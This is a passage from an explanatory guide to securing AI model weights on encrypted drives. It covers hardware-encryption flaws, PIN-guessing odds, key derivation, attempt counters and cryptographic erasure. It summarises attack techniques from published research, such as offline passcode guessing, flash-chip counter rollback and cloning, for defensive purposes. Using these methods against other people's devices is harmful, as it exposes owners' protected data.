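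The MX300 had a proper chain of keys, with PBKDF2 and a wrapped data key. But when BitLocker set up the drive, the firmware filled 18 spare password slots, all with a blank password, with copies of a key that could decrypt every data key. Meijer and van Gastel blame much of this kind of mistake on TCG Opal, an industry standard for encrypted drives. It requires drives to support several passwords for several separate areas but gives manufacturers no example of how to do this securely. The compliance tests checked only that a drive responded correctly to commands, so they could not reveal the flaw.

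Wear levelling caused a further problem on the 840 EVO. When the owner set a password, the drive replaced its unprotected data key with an encrypted one, but about one time in 20 it wrote the new version to a different place and left the old one behind. A week or so of ordinary office use was enough to overwrite the old copy, so the researchers considered the risk mostly theoretical. The risk would be greater for an archive, because a drive that goes straight into a safe might keep the old copy for years. The X600 could also keep old copies of its keys after a password change, so changing a password that someone had learned might not protect the data.

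### What manufacturers and Microsoft changed

The researchers told most of the companies in early 2018 and published their first findings that November. Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, and Samsung did so for the T3 and T5, according to TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*. Samsung advised owners of its EVO drives to use software encryption. Western Digital, which owned SanDisk, later released an update for the X600.

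Many BitLocker users had the problem without knowing it. If a drive offered its own encryption, BitLocker relied on that instead of encrypting in software. Microsoft's *Guidance for configuring BitLocker to enforce software encryption* (2018) described how administrators could override this. Changing the setting did not protect data already on the drive until the owner turned BitLocker off and encrypted the drive again. In September 2019, Microsoft made software encryption the default for newly encrypted drives, as TechCentral.ie's *Windows BitLocker no longer trusts SSD hardware protection* reported. The change did not affect drives that were already encrypted.

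These models are now old, and the study did not cover USB sticks with keypads, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are today. It is also unclear how many other drives had them at the time. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaws, *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018), listed 22 vendors. As of its last revision in November 2019, six were affected, two (Intel and Seagate) were not, and the status of the other 14 was still unknown.

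Seagate pointed out that independent laboratories had certified its drives. Certification provides some evidence of security. The datAshur is also certified, under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current US standard. iStorage's security policy describes a data key that depends on the PIN, unlike the one in the MX100. But the policy is the manufacturer's own account, and an owner cannot easily check that the chips follow it. Some earlier products fell far short of their makers' claims. Meijer and van Gastel mention the Secustick, a supposedly secure USB stick that unlocked when sent a simple command that contained no password.

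### Two layers with separate keys

An owner can use both kinds of encryption by encrypting the weights with software on a trusted computer and then copying the encrypted file to a drive that encrypts everything again. A flaw in either the drive's firmware or the software would then not be enough by itself to expose the weights, because a thief would still have to get past the other layer.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) takes this approach in its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme. The programme lets government bodies use commercial products to protect classified data stored on devices if they apply two independent layers of encryption, so that no single product has to be perfect.

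The benefit of two layers depends on their failing independently. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing, both would fail only once in 400 cases. Using the same password for both would remove much of this benefit. The MX100, for example, stored a fast hash of its password. An attacker who extracted the hash could test guesses against it quickly, then use the correct password on the software layer. Even if the passwords are different, malware can record both when they are typed on the same compromised computer, but it would get only one if the drive's password were entered on the drive's own keypad.

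Meijer and van Gastel recommended adding audited open-source encryption software and saw no need to turn off the drive's own encryption. The drives they studied encrypted everything even without a password, so turning encryption off would not make them faster. The main drawback of a second layer is a second password that the owner can lose. If the owner has a 2% chance of forgetting each password, the chance of losing access to the weights rises to almost 4%.

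### Quantum computers and recent attacks on cryptography

Some weights need protection for decades, and quantum computers could become a threat in that time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built, could search for an AES key faster than an ordinary computer. The best method known would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which would still take around 10²² years at a billion steps per second. The search for a 128-bit key would take only about 2⁶⁴ steps, so AES-256 is the better choice for a long-lived archive.

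AI has recently improved attacks on weakened versions of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It works only when AES-128 is cut from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7, and AES-256 has 14. The attacker also has to get about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of their own choosing encrypted. A drive with 140 GB of weights contains about 2³³ blocks, none of them chosen by the thief. The attack therefore poses no practical threat to an encrypted drive.

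Public-key encryption is much more vulnerable to quantum computers. It uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, so a developer shipping a drive to a customer can encrypt the data key with the customer's public key, without sending a password. But a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the older public-key methods still widely used. An attacker with such a computer could recover the data key without having to break AES-256.

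An attacker could copy such a drive now and wait until the encryption can be broken. Intelligence agencies do the same with internet traffic, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information". The owner should therefore replace the older methods before the drive leaves the building. A drive that derives its wrapping key from a password, as the datAshur does, avoids this problem because it doesn't use public-key encryption for the data key.

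For owners who need public-key encryption, the US standards body NIST has approved post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new theoretical approach to the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the company said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Outside experts said the work was very far from a practical attack and that organisations should keep switching to post-quantum methods. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended combining several methods. For a drive, the developer could derive the wrapping key from both an older method and a post-quantum one, so an attacker would have to break both.

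Signatures need the same attention, including those that protect the drive's own firmware. All the drives in Meijer and van Gastel's study had safeguards against unauthorised firmware. The MX100 used RSA signatures, and Samsung's 840 EVO used an elliptic-curve method. Someone with a large quantum computer could forge these and install firmware that ignored the limit on password attempts. An owner may be unable to replace the signature method in an existing drive. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported that the NSA has raised this problem for government equipment in general and advises buyers to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures.

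On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not name any affected algorithm, but said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that they are withholding their methods. The announcement does not mention AES or encrypted drives, so an owner cannot tell from it whether a particular drive is affected.

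## How are password guesses slowed, counted and stopped?

Only a strong password and a slow key calculation protect against offline guessing, where a thief tries passwords on a copy of the encrypted data. When the thief has to guess on the drive itself, the controller can count wrong guesses and stop accepting them, so even a short PIN may be enough. But a short PIN works only if the thief can't guess on a copy or reset the count, and researchers have found drives that allow each of these attacks.

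### How long offline guessing takes

Engineers measure the randomness of a password in bits. A password picked at random from 2ᴴ equally likely possibilities has H bits, so a random six-digit PIN, which is one of a million, has about 20. A thief who works through all the possibilities will on average succeed about halfway. If r is the number of guesses per second, the average time is:

2ᴴ⁻¹ / r

At 10,000 guesses a second, a random six-digit PIN takes about 50 seconds to guess on average. Each extra bit of entropy doubles the average time. A password with 40 bits takes about 1.7 years, and one with 80 bits takes about two trillion years.

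The value of r depends heavily on the drive's design. Deeg (2022), in *Hacking More Secure Portable Storage Devices*, measured 14.8 million guesses a second against the Verbatim Keypad Secure, a USB drive with a keypad. The computer had only two logical processors, yet it found an eight-digit passcode in two seconds. The table gives the average time to guess random passwords at that rate and at two slower ones.

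| Random password | 10 guesses a second | 10,000 a second | 14.8 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 14 hours | 50 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 8 digits | 58 days | 83 minutes | 3.4 seconds |
| 12 digits | 1,600 years | 1.6 years | 9.4 hours |
| 15 digits | 1.6 million years | 1,600 years | 1.1 years |
| 80 bits | 2 quadrillion years | 2 trillion years | 1.3 billion years |

These times are for one computer, and a thief with 1,000 computers needs a thousandth of the time. At 10,000 guesses a second each, the computers would find a 40-bit password in about 15 hours. The expense of that many computers could easily be justified for weights that cost millions to produce. An 80-bit password would still take about two billion years to find.

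People can remember a password this strong if it is made of words. Seven words picked at random from a list of 7,776 have about 90 bits of entropy. The owner has to pick them with dice or a random number generator, because words a person thinks of are much easier to predict.

### Making each guess slower

A key derivation function lowers r by deliberately slowing the step from password to wrapping key. The owner performs this step once per unlock and barely notices a one-second delay, while the thief has to repeat it for every guess.

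PBKDF2, the function in the datAshur stick described earlier, slows each guess by repeating a simple calculation many times. The calculation needs hardly any memory, so a graphics card can use its thousands of small processors to test thousands of guesses at once, which removes much of the intended delay.

Argon2id makes each guess use a lot of memory as well as time. It works in four steps:

1. It mixes the password with the salt and the chosen settings, and uses the result to fill the first few blocks of memory. Each block holds 1,024 bytes.
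2. It calculates every further block from the one before it and from another, earlier block, until it has filled the chosen amount of memory.
3. If the settings call for more passes, it goes through the memory again and changes every block.
4. It combines the last blocks into the key.

A thief who kept only some of the blocks to save memory would have to recalculate the missing ones repeatedly, because the calculation keeps returning to earlier blocks. During the first half of the first pass, the choice of earlier block does not depend on the password, which limits what malicious software on the same computer can learn by observing which parts of memory are in use. After that, the choice depends on the password, which makes shortcuts harder.

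RFC 9106 (2021), the specification of Argon2, recommends one pass over 2 GiB of memory, divided into four lanes that the computer can fill in parallel. For computers with much less memory, it recommends three passes over 64 MiB, also with four lanes. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends a minimum of two passes over 19 MiB with one lane for websites, whose servers may have to check many logins at once. Someone who unlocks a weights file a few times a year can use 2 GiB or more, since any computer that can run a large model has far more memory than that.

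The memory requirement limits how many guesses a thief can test at once. A graphics card with 24 GiB of memory can hold at most 12 guesses at 2 GiB each, or 384 at 64 MiB each. If each 2 GiB guess took one second, r would be at most 12 for that card.

The small chips inside encrypted USB sticks usually have far too little memory for these settings, so Argon2id is more useful in software that encrypts the weights on a computer before they reach the drive. LUKS2, the usual format for disk encryption on Linux, uses Argon2id by default. Kingston's IronKey Keypad 200 (KP200), a USB stick with a keypad, uses PBKDF2, according to its *IronKey Keypad 200 Series FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025).

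No key derivation function can protect a short PIN from offline guessing. Making each guess 1,000 times slower helps about as much as adding three random digits. Even at one guess a second, a thief would find a six-digit PIN in less than six days on average. An owner who wants a short PIN needs a drive that forces the thief to guess on the drive itself.

### The odds when the drive counts

If a drive allows n tries at a PIN picked at random from N possibilities, a thief's chance of guessing it is n/N. For ten tries at a random six-digit PIN, that is 1 in 100,000. Faster computers don't help the thief, because the drive accepts only ten guesses.

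The KP200 requires a PIN of at least eight digits and allows ten consecutive wrong tries, so the chance of guessing an eight-digit PIN at random is one in 10 million. iStorage gives odds of one in a million for the datAshur Pro 3.0, which allows ten tries at a PIN of at least seven digits. According to Kingston, FIPS 140-3 requires the chance of a correct random guess within one minute to be below one in 100,000. Both figures are well below that, and the KP200 meets the requirement over any length of time because its limit does not reset after a minute.

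Only consecutive mistakes count towards the limit, so entering the correct PIN resets the count. Someone who can reach the drive repeatedly, such as a colleague or a cleaner, could try a few guesses on each visit and wait for the owner to unlock the drive before trying again. At nine guesses a visit, 100 visits would give 900 guesses, which is only about one chance in 110,000 against a random eight-digit PIN. The owner of an archived drive might not unlock it for years, so the count would not reset during that time.

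### Why chosen PINs are much weaker

All these odds assume a random PIN, but people tend to choose PINs they can remember, and thieves try the popular ones first. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, 2012) estimates how often a thief could guess the four-digit PIN of a bank card, using PIN-like codes from other settings and a survey of more than 1,100 bank customers. A thief who knew the victim's date of birth, which most people carry on an identity document, could expect to succeed once in 11 to 18 stolen wallets. Even ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN would succeed only once in 1,000.

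Longer PINs are not necessarily safer. Markert, Bailey, Golla and colleagues (2020) studied the phone PINs that 1,220 people chose in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*. The six-digit PINs were hardly any safer than the four-digit ones, and possibly less safe, against a thief with 10, 30 or 100 guesses.

An attacker who tries the ten most common four-digit PINs has at least a one in 1,000 chance of success, however people choose their PINs. Ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a one in 100,000 chance. If six-digit PINs chosen by people are no harder to guess than four-digit ones, ten guesses are at least 100 times more likely to find a chosen six-digit PIN than a random one.

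Both studies were about bank cards and phones, and the owner of valuable weights may take more care. Still, an eight-digit PIN is the right length for a full date, and a century has only about 36,500 dates, compared with 100 million eight-digit numbers. A thief who has researched the owner would start with family birthdays.

The KP200 rejects PINs that repeat one digit or follow a simple sequence, but Kingston says this rules out only 270 combinations. Its keys also have letters, so that owners can spell a word. One example in Kingston's *IronKey Keypad 200 User Manual* (2022) is "Password", which would be among a thief's first guesses. The KP200 comes without a PIN, so the owner has to set one before using it. The datAshur Pro 3.0 comes with a preset PIN that is listed in iStorage's public security policy, so a thief could unlock the drive on the first try if the owner never changed it.

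The simplest remedy is a randomly generated PIN. If the drive stays in a safe, the owner can keep a written copy of the PIN in a different safe.

### How a drive keeps count

A drive has to store its count of wrong guesses in memory that survives without power. Otherwise a thief could unplug the drive just before reaching the limit and start again from zero.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the drive checked the password first and recorded a failure afterwards. A thief could cut the power in the moment between the two, and the drive would have no record of the wrong guess. A well-designed drive therefore records the attempt before it checks the password:

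1. It reads the counter, and stops if no attempts remain.
2. It subtracts one attempt, saves the new value and reads it back to make sure that the change has taken effect.
3. It calculates the wrapping key from the password and checks whether it decrypts the data key.
4. If the password is correct, it restores the full number of attempts.

Cutting the power after the second step doesn't help a thief, because the drive has already counted the guess. If the power fails while the owner is entering the correct password, the owner loses one attempt but gets it back at the next successful unlock.

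### Locking, delaying and erasing

After repeated wrong guesses, a drive can lock, impose a delay or erase itself. These responses create different problems for the thief and the owner.

A locked drive accepts no more passwords but still holds the data and the keys. According to the *Flash Padlock 3 User Manual*, a quickly flickering red light means that failed attempts have locked the stick, and neither the user's nor the administrator's password will then work. The owner may still be able to recover the data, but a thief with a laboratory could also try to attack the encrypted data key, which remains on the drive.

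A growing delay slows guessing without forbidding it. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes how the iPhone 5c used this method under iOS 9. After five consecutive wrong passcodes, the phone made the user wait about five seconds. Further mistakes raised the wait to one minute, then 5, 15 and finally 60 minutes. At one guess an hour, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 14 months. An owner who mistyped a few times would lose only minutes.

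Delays are harder to enforce on a USB stick than on a phone. A stick without its own power supply has no running clock while unplugged, so it cannot measure how long it was disconnected. If it has saved the number of failed guesses, it can restart the full delay whenever it receives power.

Erasure destroys the keys, so even the correct password can no longer unlock the data. The iPhone offered this as an option after ten consecutive wrong guesses. It is the strongest response against a thief, because opening the case or waiting for a better attack won't help later. It is also the only one of the three responses that always permanently locks the owner out of the data on the drive.

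### The KP200's separate limits

The KP200 can have a User PIN, an Admin PIN or both, and it counts wrong attempts at each separately. What happens after ten consecutive mistakes depends on which PINs exist and which one the person was trying to enter, as Kingston sets out:

| PINs on the drive | Ten wrong entries of | What the drive deletes | Can anyone still open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and Admin | User PIN | The User PIN only | Yes, with the Admin PIN |
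| User and Admin | Admin PIN | Both PINs, the data key and all data | No |
| User only | User PIN | The PIN, the data key and all data | No |
| Admin only | Admin PIN | The PIN, the data key and all data | No |

This arrangement suits a company. A courier who keeps mistyping the User PIN loses access, but an administrator at the office can open the drive and set a new User PIN. Entering the Admin PIN on a locked drive also deletes the User PIN, so the courier would normally notice if an administrator had opened the drive.

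The KP200 starts with only a User PIN, and until an Admin PIN is set, ten wrong entries destroy everything on the drive. People who own a drive alone may not realise that this harsher rule applies to them. Setting an Admin PIN and storing it separately gives the owner a second chance.

The second PIN also helps a thief slightly, because after ten failures at the User PIN, the thief still has ten tries at the Admin PIN. If both are random eight-digit numbers, the total chance of success doubles to one in 5 million, a small enough risk to accept for a way to recover the data. The danger is greater if the administrator chose a weak PIN. It is also greater if every drive in the company has the same Admin PIN, because a thief who discovered it could open them all.

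NIST's *Certificate #5133* validates the KP200 at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 until 15 December 2029. The standard's requirement on guessing concerns random attempts, so the certificate is no assurance that the PINs people choose are hard to guess.

### Resetting the count

Counter rollback defeats an attempt limit by restoring an earlier state of the drive's memory. If a thief copies the memory while ten attempts remain, uses some of them and then restores the copy, the drive again has ten attempts left. The thief can repeat this as often as the memory allows.

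A thief can restore an old counter value in ordinary flash memory because the memory keeps no record of which data is newest. The memory often sits in a separate chip, which a skilled person can remove and connect to other equipment. Encrypting the counter does not help, because the thief can restore the old contents without understanding them. An authentication tag does not help either, because the old contents include an old tag that is still valid. Meijer and van Gastel used the same weakness to unlock a Samsung T5 by restoring one old encrypted block.

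### The iPhone 5c experiment

The best-known demonstration of counter rollback was on a phone. The FBI had recovered an iPhone 5c from a suspect in the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, but could not unlock it. A US judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's security features, but Apple refused. Several experts suggested counter rollback as an alternative. James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected the idea at a press conference in March 2016, saying "It doesn't work". Later that month the Justice Department dropped its case against Apple because it had got the data.

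Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, then tested whether rollback would have worked. The iPhone 5c calculated the wrapping key from the passcode and a secret number built into its main chip. Even the phone's own software could not read that number, so every guess had to run on that phone. But the phone kept its record of wrong attempts in a separate flash memory chip.

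Skorobogatov detached this chip from a phone and wired it so that he could connect it to either the phone or a purpose-built circuit board. The board copied the chip's 8 GB in about 80 minutes. After six wrong passcodes, he restored the parts of the memory that had changed, and the phone allowed another six attempts before it imposed the one-minute delay again. The count of wrong passcodes never reached ten, so the optional erasure would not have started.

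Restoring the same chip repeatedly wears out its flash memory. Trying every four-digit passcode would take up to 1,667 restorations, which is within the few thousand rewrites such a chip can usually withstand. Trying every six-digit passcode would take more than 160,000, and the chip would very likely fail first. Skorobogatov therefore also made a working clone of the chip. Someone with several clones could use one in the phone while restoring the others, which would save time and leave the original untouched.

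| Method | Time for six guesses | All four-digit passcodes | All six-digit passcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original chip | 90 seconds | About 40 hours | Almost 6 months, if the chip survived |
| Rotating clones | 45 seconds | About 20 hours | About 3 months |

These are maximum times, and the average would be half as long. Skorobogatov projected them from the length of a single cycle and did not try all the passcodes. Swapping chips by hand for 20 hours would be laborious, so he recommends automating it. But the experiment did prove that the phone could not distinguish restored memory from current memory.

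It also showed that the attack needed less than $100 worth of parts from ordinary electronics suppliers. The difficult part was working out Apple's undocumented connection between the two chips. An exact copy of the visible data did not start the phone, because the chip also had hidden pages that needed copying. Skorobogatov regarded most of these obstacles as security through obscurity, meaning they worked only until somebody studied them.

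The paper proposes that the memory chip and the main chip authenticate each other properly instead of relying on a secret connection. It also proposes a challenge-response exchange in software, in which each request contains a fresh number that the reply must reflect, so that an attacker can't replay old data. It advises users to choose passcodes with at least six digits, or preferably eight characters. By the same arithmetic as in the table, trying every eight-digit number with clones would take up to 24 years.

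### Counters that resist rollback

A secure element is a small, hardened chip that keeps the counter in its own internal memory instead of in a separate memory chip. It also checks the password and releases the data key only if the password is correct. A thief can still copy the drive's main flash memory, but restoring that copy won't reset the counter because the counter isn't stored there. To change the count, the thief would have to break into the secure element, which is much harder than removing an ordinary chip.

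Replay-protected memory is a cheaper defence. Many drives use eMMC, a type of flash chip with its own small controller, and this type includes a protected area for data such as counters. As Skorobogatov (2021), in *Teardown and feasibility study of IronKey*, explains, the manufacturer activates the area by permanently setting a secret key. The drive's main controller also needs this key. The protection then works differently for writing and reading:

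- For each write, the main controller sends the new data with a code calculated from the data, the key and the current number of writes. The memory accepts the data only if the code is right, then raises the number of writes by one. A recording of an earlier write no longer works, because it contains an old number.
- For each read, the main controller sends a fresh random number. The memory returns the data with a code that depends on that number, so a recording of an earlier reply does not work either.

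This stops an attacker who communicates with the eMMC chip in the normal way, but it may not stop one who gets inside the package. In the eMMC chip that Skorobogatov took apart, the small controller had no rewritable permanent memory of its own, so it must have kept the number of writes in the ordinary flash memory beside it. Skorobogatov concluded that someone with direct access to that memory could restore the protected area as well, but he did not carry out this attack. A thief could also produce valid codes if the main controller stores the secret key where the thief can read it.

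The manufacturer also has to switch the protection on. Skorobogatov rolled back the counters of three encrypted USB sticks, none of which had a secure element. One contained an eMMC chip with a replay-protected area that the manufacturer had never activated. Two of the three sticks were certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, so that certification does not prove that a counter can resist rollback.

Rollback only restores a thief's ability to guess on the drive, at the drive's own speed, so a long random PIN still protects the data. At six guesses every 45 seconds, finding a random 12-digit PIN would take more than 100,000 years on average. If the design allowed fast offline guessing, a thief could find the same PIN in hours.

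### The Verbatim drive whose limit did not work

Verbatim advertised that its Keypad Secure drive would lock and require reformatting after 20 failed passcode attempts, but it did neither when the German security company SySS tested it. Matthias Deeg of SySS reported the flaw to Verbatim in January 2022. *SYSS-2022-004* (Deeg, 2022) describes entering more than 20 wrong passcodes in a row, then unlocking the drive with the correct one and finding all the data intact. The drive never locked, so SySS could not determine how many attempts would trigger the lock. The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-28386* (2022), also lists a Verbatim portable hard disk with the same problem.

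SySS nevertheless rated the missing limit as a low risk, because a much faster attack made it almost irrelevant. Deeg (2022) found in *SYSS-2022-001* that the drive could not prevent offline guessing. Its keypad chip turned a passcode of 5 to 12 digits into the wrapping key, and the drive stored the encrypted data key in one sector of an ordinary solid-state disk inside the case. To check a passcode, the drive decrypted that sector and looked for a fixed pattern of four bytes.

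Anyone who worked out the keypad chip's calculation could repeat it for every possible passcode and apply the same check to a copy of the sector. This attack reached 14.8 million guesses a second, fast enough for one modest computer to try every passcode the drive allows, from 5 to 12 digits, in about 21 hours. The iPhone 5c did not have this weakness, because its calculation depended on a secret that never left the main chip. A working limit of 20 attempts would have stopped someone guessing at the keypad, but not someone who had removed the disk.

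SySS reported the flaws to Verbatim three times between January and March 2022 and published them in June, when it knew of no fix. Verbatim released firmware updates later that year, according to heise online's *Verbatim's encrypting USB drives remain insecure*. In 2025, Deeg examined the drive again with the latest update installed. *SYSS-2025-015* (Deeg, 2025) reports that Verbatim had switched the encryption to the stronger XTS mode and changed how the drive checked the passcode. But the wrapping key still depended only on the passcode and a fixed value, so offline guessing still worked. A new version of Deeg's program recovered an eight-digit passcode and the data key.

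SySS reported this to Verbatim in February and March 2025 and published the finding that October, again knowing of no fix. heise online reports that two other Verbatim products have the same basic design, and questions whether the company can make the hardware secure at all. The 2025 advisory covers only offline guessing, so it does not show whether the updates fixed the 20-attempt limit.

Before copying any weights to a new drive, an owner can test its advertised limit by entering wrong passwords until the drive locks or erases itself. This test would have exposed Verbatim's broken limit in a few minutes. It can't show whether the drive allows offline guessing or counter rollback, because both bypass the limit without changing how the keypad behaves. Without independent evidence that the drive prevents both, it is safest to assume that a capable thief can guess offline. The weights then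 need a layer of software encryption with a random password of about 80 bits.

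## How does a drive destroy its own data?

An encrypted drive that erases itself usually destroys only its data key and leaves the encrypted weights in place. This method, cryptographic erasure, takes less than a second, while overwriting a terabyte takes more than an hour. It works only if no other copy of the key survives, and it may come too late if a thief has already copied the drive.

### Overwriting, erasing the key and breaking the drive

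Overwriting replaces the weights with zeros or other harmless data. At 250 MB/s, one pass over 1 TB takes 67 minutes, and the drive needs power throughout. If a thief unplugs it after a minute, it has overwritten only 15 GB, or 1.5% of the data.

A data key is only 32 bytes long, or 64 bytes in XTS mode. A flash chip can erase the area that holds the key in a few thousandths of a second. Many solid-state drives can also erase all their flash cells without writing new data. This is called a block erase, and it usually takes seconds or minutes.

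Physical destruction works even on a broken drive, but the owner must still have the drive and the right equipment. A draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, NIST's advice on erasing storage, warns that a laboratory may still be able to read parts of a drive that has been bent, cut or shot through (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). It also advises against shredding or pulverising anything but the least sensitive media. Current flash chips store more than a gigabyte per square millimetre, so even a small fragment may hold a lot of data. Melting the drive or burning it to ash is safer.

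| Method | Time for 1 TB | Power the drive needs | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 67 minutes per pass at 250 MB/s | Throughout | On flash, possibly old copies of the data |
| Block erase | Usually seconds or minutes | Throughout | Nothing, if the command works properly |
| Cryptographic erasure | Less than a second | For a moment | All the encrypted data |
| Physical destruction | Depends on the equipment | None | Ash or fragments, which may be readable if they are too large |

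### Why overwriting misses data on flash

A flash chip divides its cells into pages and groups the pages into blocks. Writing to a page can only change 1s to 0s. To change any of them back, the controller has to erase the whole block, which typically contains dozens or hundreds of pages. Doing this for every small change would be slow and wear out the cells, so the controller writes the new version to an empty page and records its location. The old version stays in place until the controller erases its block, perhaps much later.

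The computer can't overwrite the old version because the controller gives it access only to the current one. Drives also contain spare flash that the computer can't address directly. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp et al., 2011) reported that the drives tested had 6% to 25% more flash than advertised. On a 1 TB drive, that would be 60 to 250 GB, and 250 GB is more than enough for a complete 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter.

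The researchers also saved 1,000 small files on a drive, took it apart and found up to 16 old copies of some files. Leftover copies are more dangerous for keys than for weights, because a thief cannot run a model from a few scattered pieces of its weights but can decrypt all the data with one surviving copy of an unprotected data key.

Overwriting works much better on magnetic hard disks, where new data normally replaces the old data in the same place. Wei and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone recovering large amounts of data from a properly overwritten hard disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the many passes with different patterns that some older standards called for, because the extra passes add very little protection.

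### The 2011 erasure experiments

Wei and colleagues tested whether erasure methods designed for hard disks also worked on flash. They filled 12 flash drives, three of which connected by USB, with a recognisable pattern that carried serial numbers. After applying an erasure method, they took the drive apart and read its chips without going through the controller. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler version would cost as little as $200.

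| Method | Tested on | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in erase command | Eight drives that claimed to support it | Nothing on four, everything on one. Two erased properly only under certain conditions, and one was impossible to check |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Eight drives without encryption | Usually nothing after two passes, but about 1 GB on one drive after 20 |
| Overwriting a single file, by 13 published methods | Solid-state drives and a USB drive | In each method's worst run, 4% to 76% of the file on solid-state drives and 0.6% to 85% on USB |
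| Overwriting the free space 100 times | One solid-state drive and one USB stick | 79% to 87% of the deleted data on the solid-state drive, 53% to 64% on the stick |
| Applying a strong magnetic field | Seven flash chips | Everything |

In the most worrying result, a drive reported a successful erasure even though all its data was intact. A computer could still open its file system, and an owner who trusted the report might have sold the drive with everything on it. Two other drives had a bug that often limited the erasure to the first sector, but they reported the failure.

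One drive that encrypted all its data erased itself in under a second by deleting the key. Researchers could not check whether the key was really gone, because the chips would contain scrambled data either way. They favoured a method called SAFE, in which the drive first destroys the key and then erases every block. An inspector can then take the drive apart and confirm at least that the blocks are empty.

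These drives are now very old, and 12 were too few to show how often erase commands failed even then. None of the three USB devices had a built-in erase command, because the USB storage standard of the time did not support one. But overwriting a single file on flash is still unreliable, because today's controllers still write new data to new places.

### What current standards require

In September 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as SP 800-88 Revision 2, to replace an edition from 2014. It groups erasure methods by the attacker they should stop:

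- **Clear** stops someone who tries to read the old data through the drive's normal connection.
- **Purge** also stops a laboratory with the most advanced techniques, and may leave the drive usable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purge and makes the drive unusable.

Overwriting a flash drive from a computer does not count as a purge. KillDisk, which sells overwriting software, acknowledges that its own method does not qualify as one. Cryptographic erasure counts as a purge if it meets NIST's conditions. For most other techniques, NIST refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications, or another standard that their organisation has approved.

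Neither the draft nor the final version normally requires anyone to inspect the memory afterwards. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard tell owners to check the reported status and look for errors. This check would have missed the 2011 drive that reported success but erased nothing. The guidelines partly address this by recommending that owners seek assurances from the manufacturer, but owners have little way to test those assurances. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), a January 2026 presentation for the storage industry, lists what counts as proof of erasure among the questions still open.

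### What cryptographic erasure requires

Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key, works only if the owner encrypted the weights before they reached the drive, because it does nothing to unencrypted pieces left in the flash. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it if the owner turned on encryption after storing data on the drive, or may have done so, unless someone properly erased the drive before encryption was turned on.

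Every usable copy of the data key must also be gone. If the data key exists only in encrypted form, destroying the only wrapping key is enough. But if the wrapping key is derived from a password, anyone who knows the password can recalculate it, so the drive has to destroy the encrypted data key itself. A backup of the key in the owner's safe also counts as a copy, and an owner who keeps it can't be sure that nobody will read the drive again. It is better to keep a second copy of the weights, encrypted with a different key, so that the first drive's key can be erased completely.

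The cells that held the key must keep no trace of it, and neither must cells holding old copies that the controller left behind, as sometimes happened on the Samsung 840 EVO. Even an erased cell may hold a slightly different charge depending on its earlier value. Wei and colleagues thought that a single erase might not be enough for chips that store one bit per cell, though they did not test this. For clearing keys, NIST now refers to the methods in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys.

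The encryption has to be strong, because a thief can keep the scrambled weights indefinitely. The final guidelines require a security strength of at least 128 bits, according to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. They also require a record of each erasure that covers the device, its encryption settings, how the owner handled the keys and any errors. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of the XTS encryption standard recommends encrypting at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) with one key and forbids more than 256 TiB. A 2 TB weights file exceeds the recommended limit for one key.

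Software encryption makes these conditions harder to meet because the program stores its encrypted data key in ordinary flash, where the computer may not be able to erase every old copy. An owner disposing of such a drive should use its built-in purge command if it has one, and otherwise physically destroy the drive.

### What can trigger an erasure

A drive can erase itself only if something triggers the erasure while the drive has power. Most encrypted USB sticks get their power from the computer, so they can't react to anything while unplugged.

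| Trigger | Does it need a battery? | Does it need a connection? | How a thief might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many wrong passwords | No | No | Guess on a copy, or reset the count |
| Erase password | No | No | Copy the drive before asking for the password |
| Detected tampering | Yes, to work while unplugged | No | Disable the sensor, or wait for the battery to run out |
| Remote command | Only if the drive has no other power | Yes | Keep the drive offline |
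| Expiry date | Yes, for a reliable clock | No, unless the date comes from a server | Change the date on the computer, if the drive relies on it |

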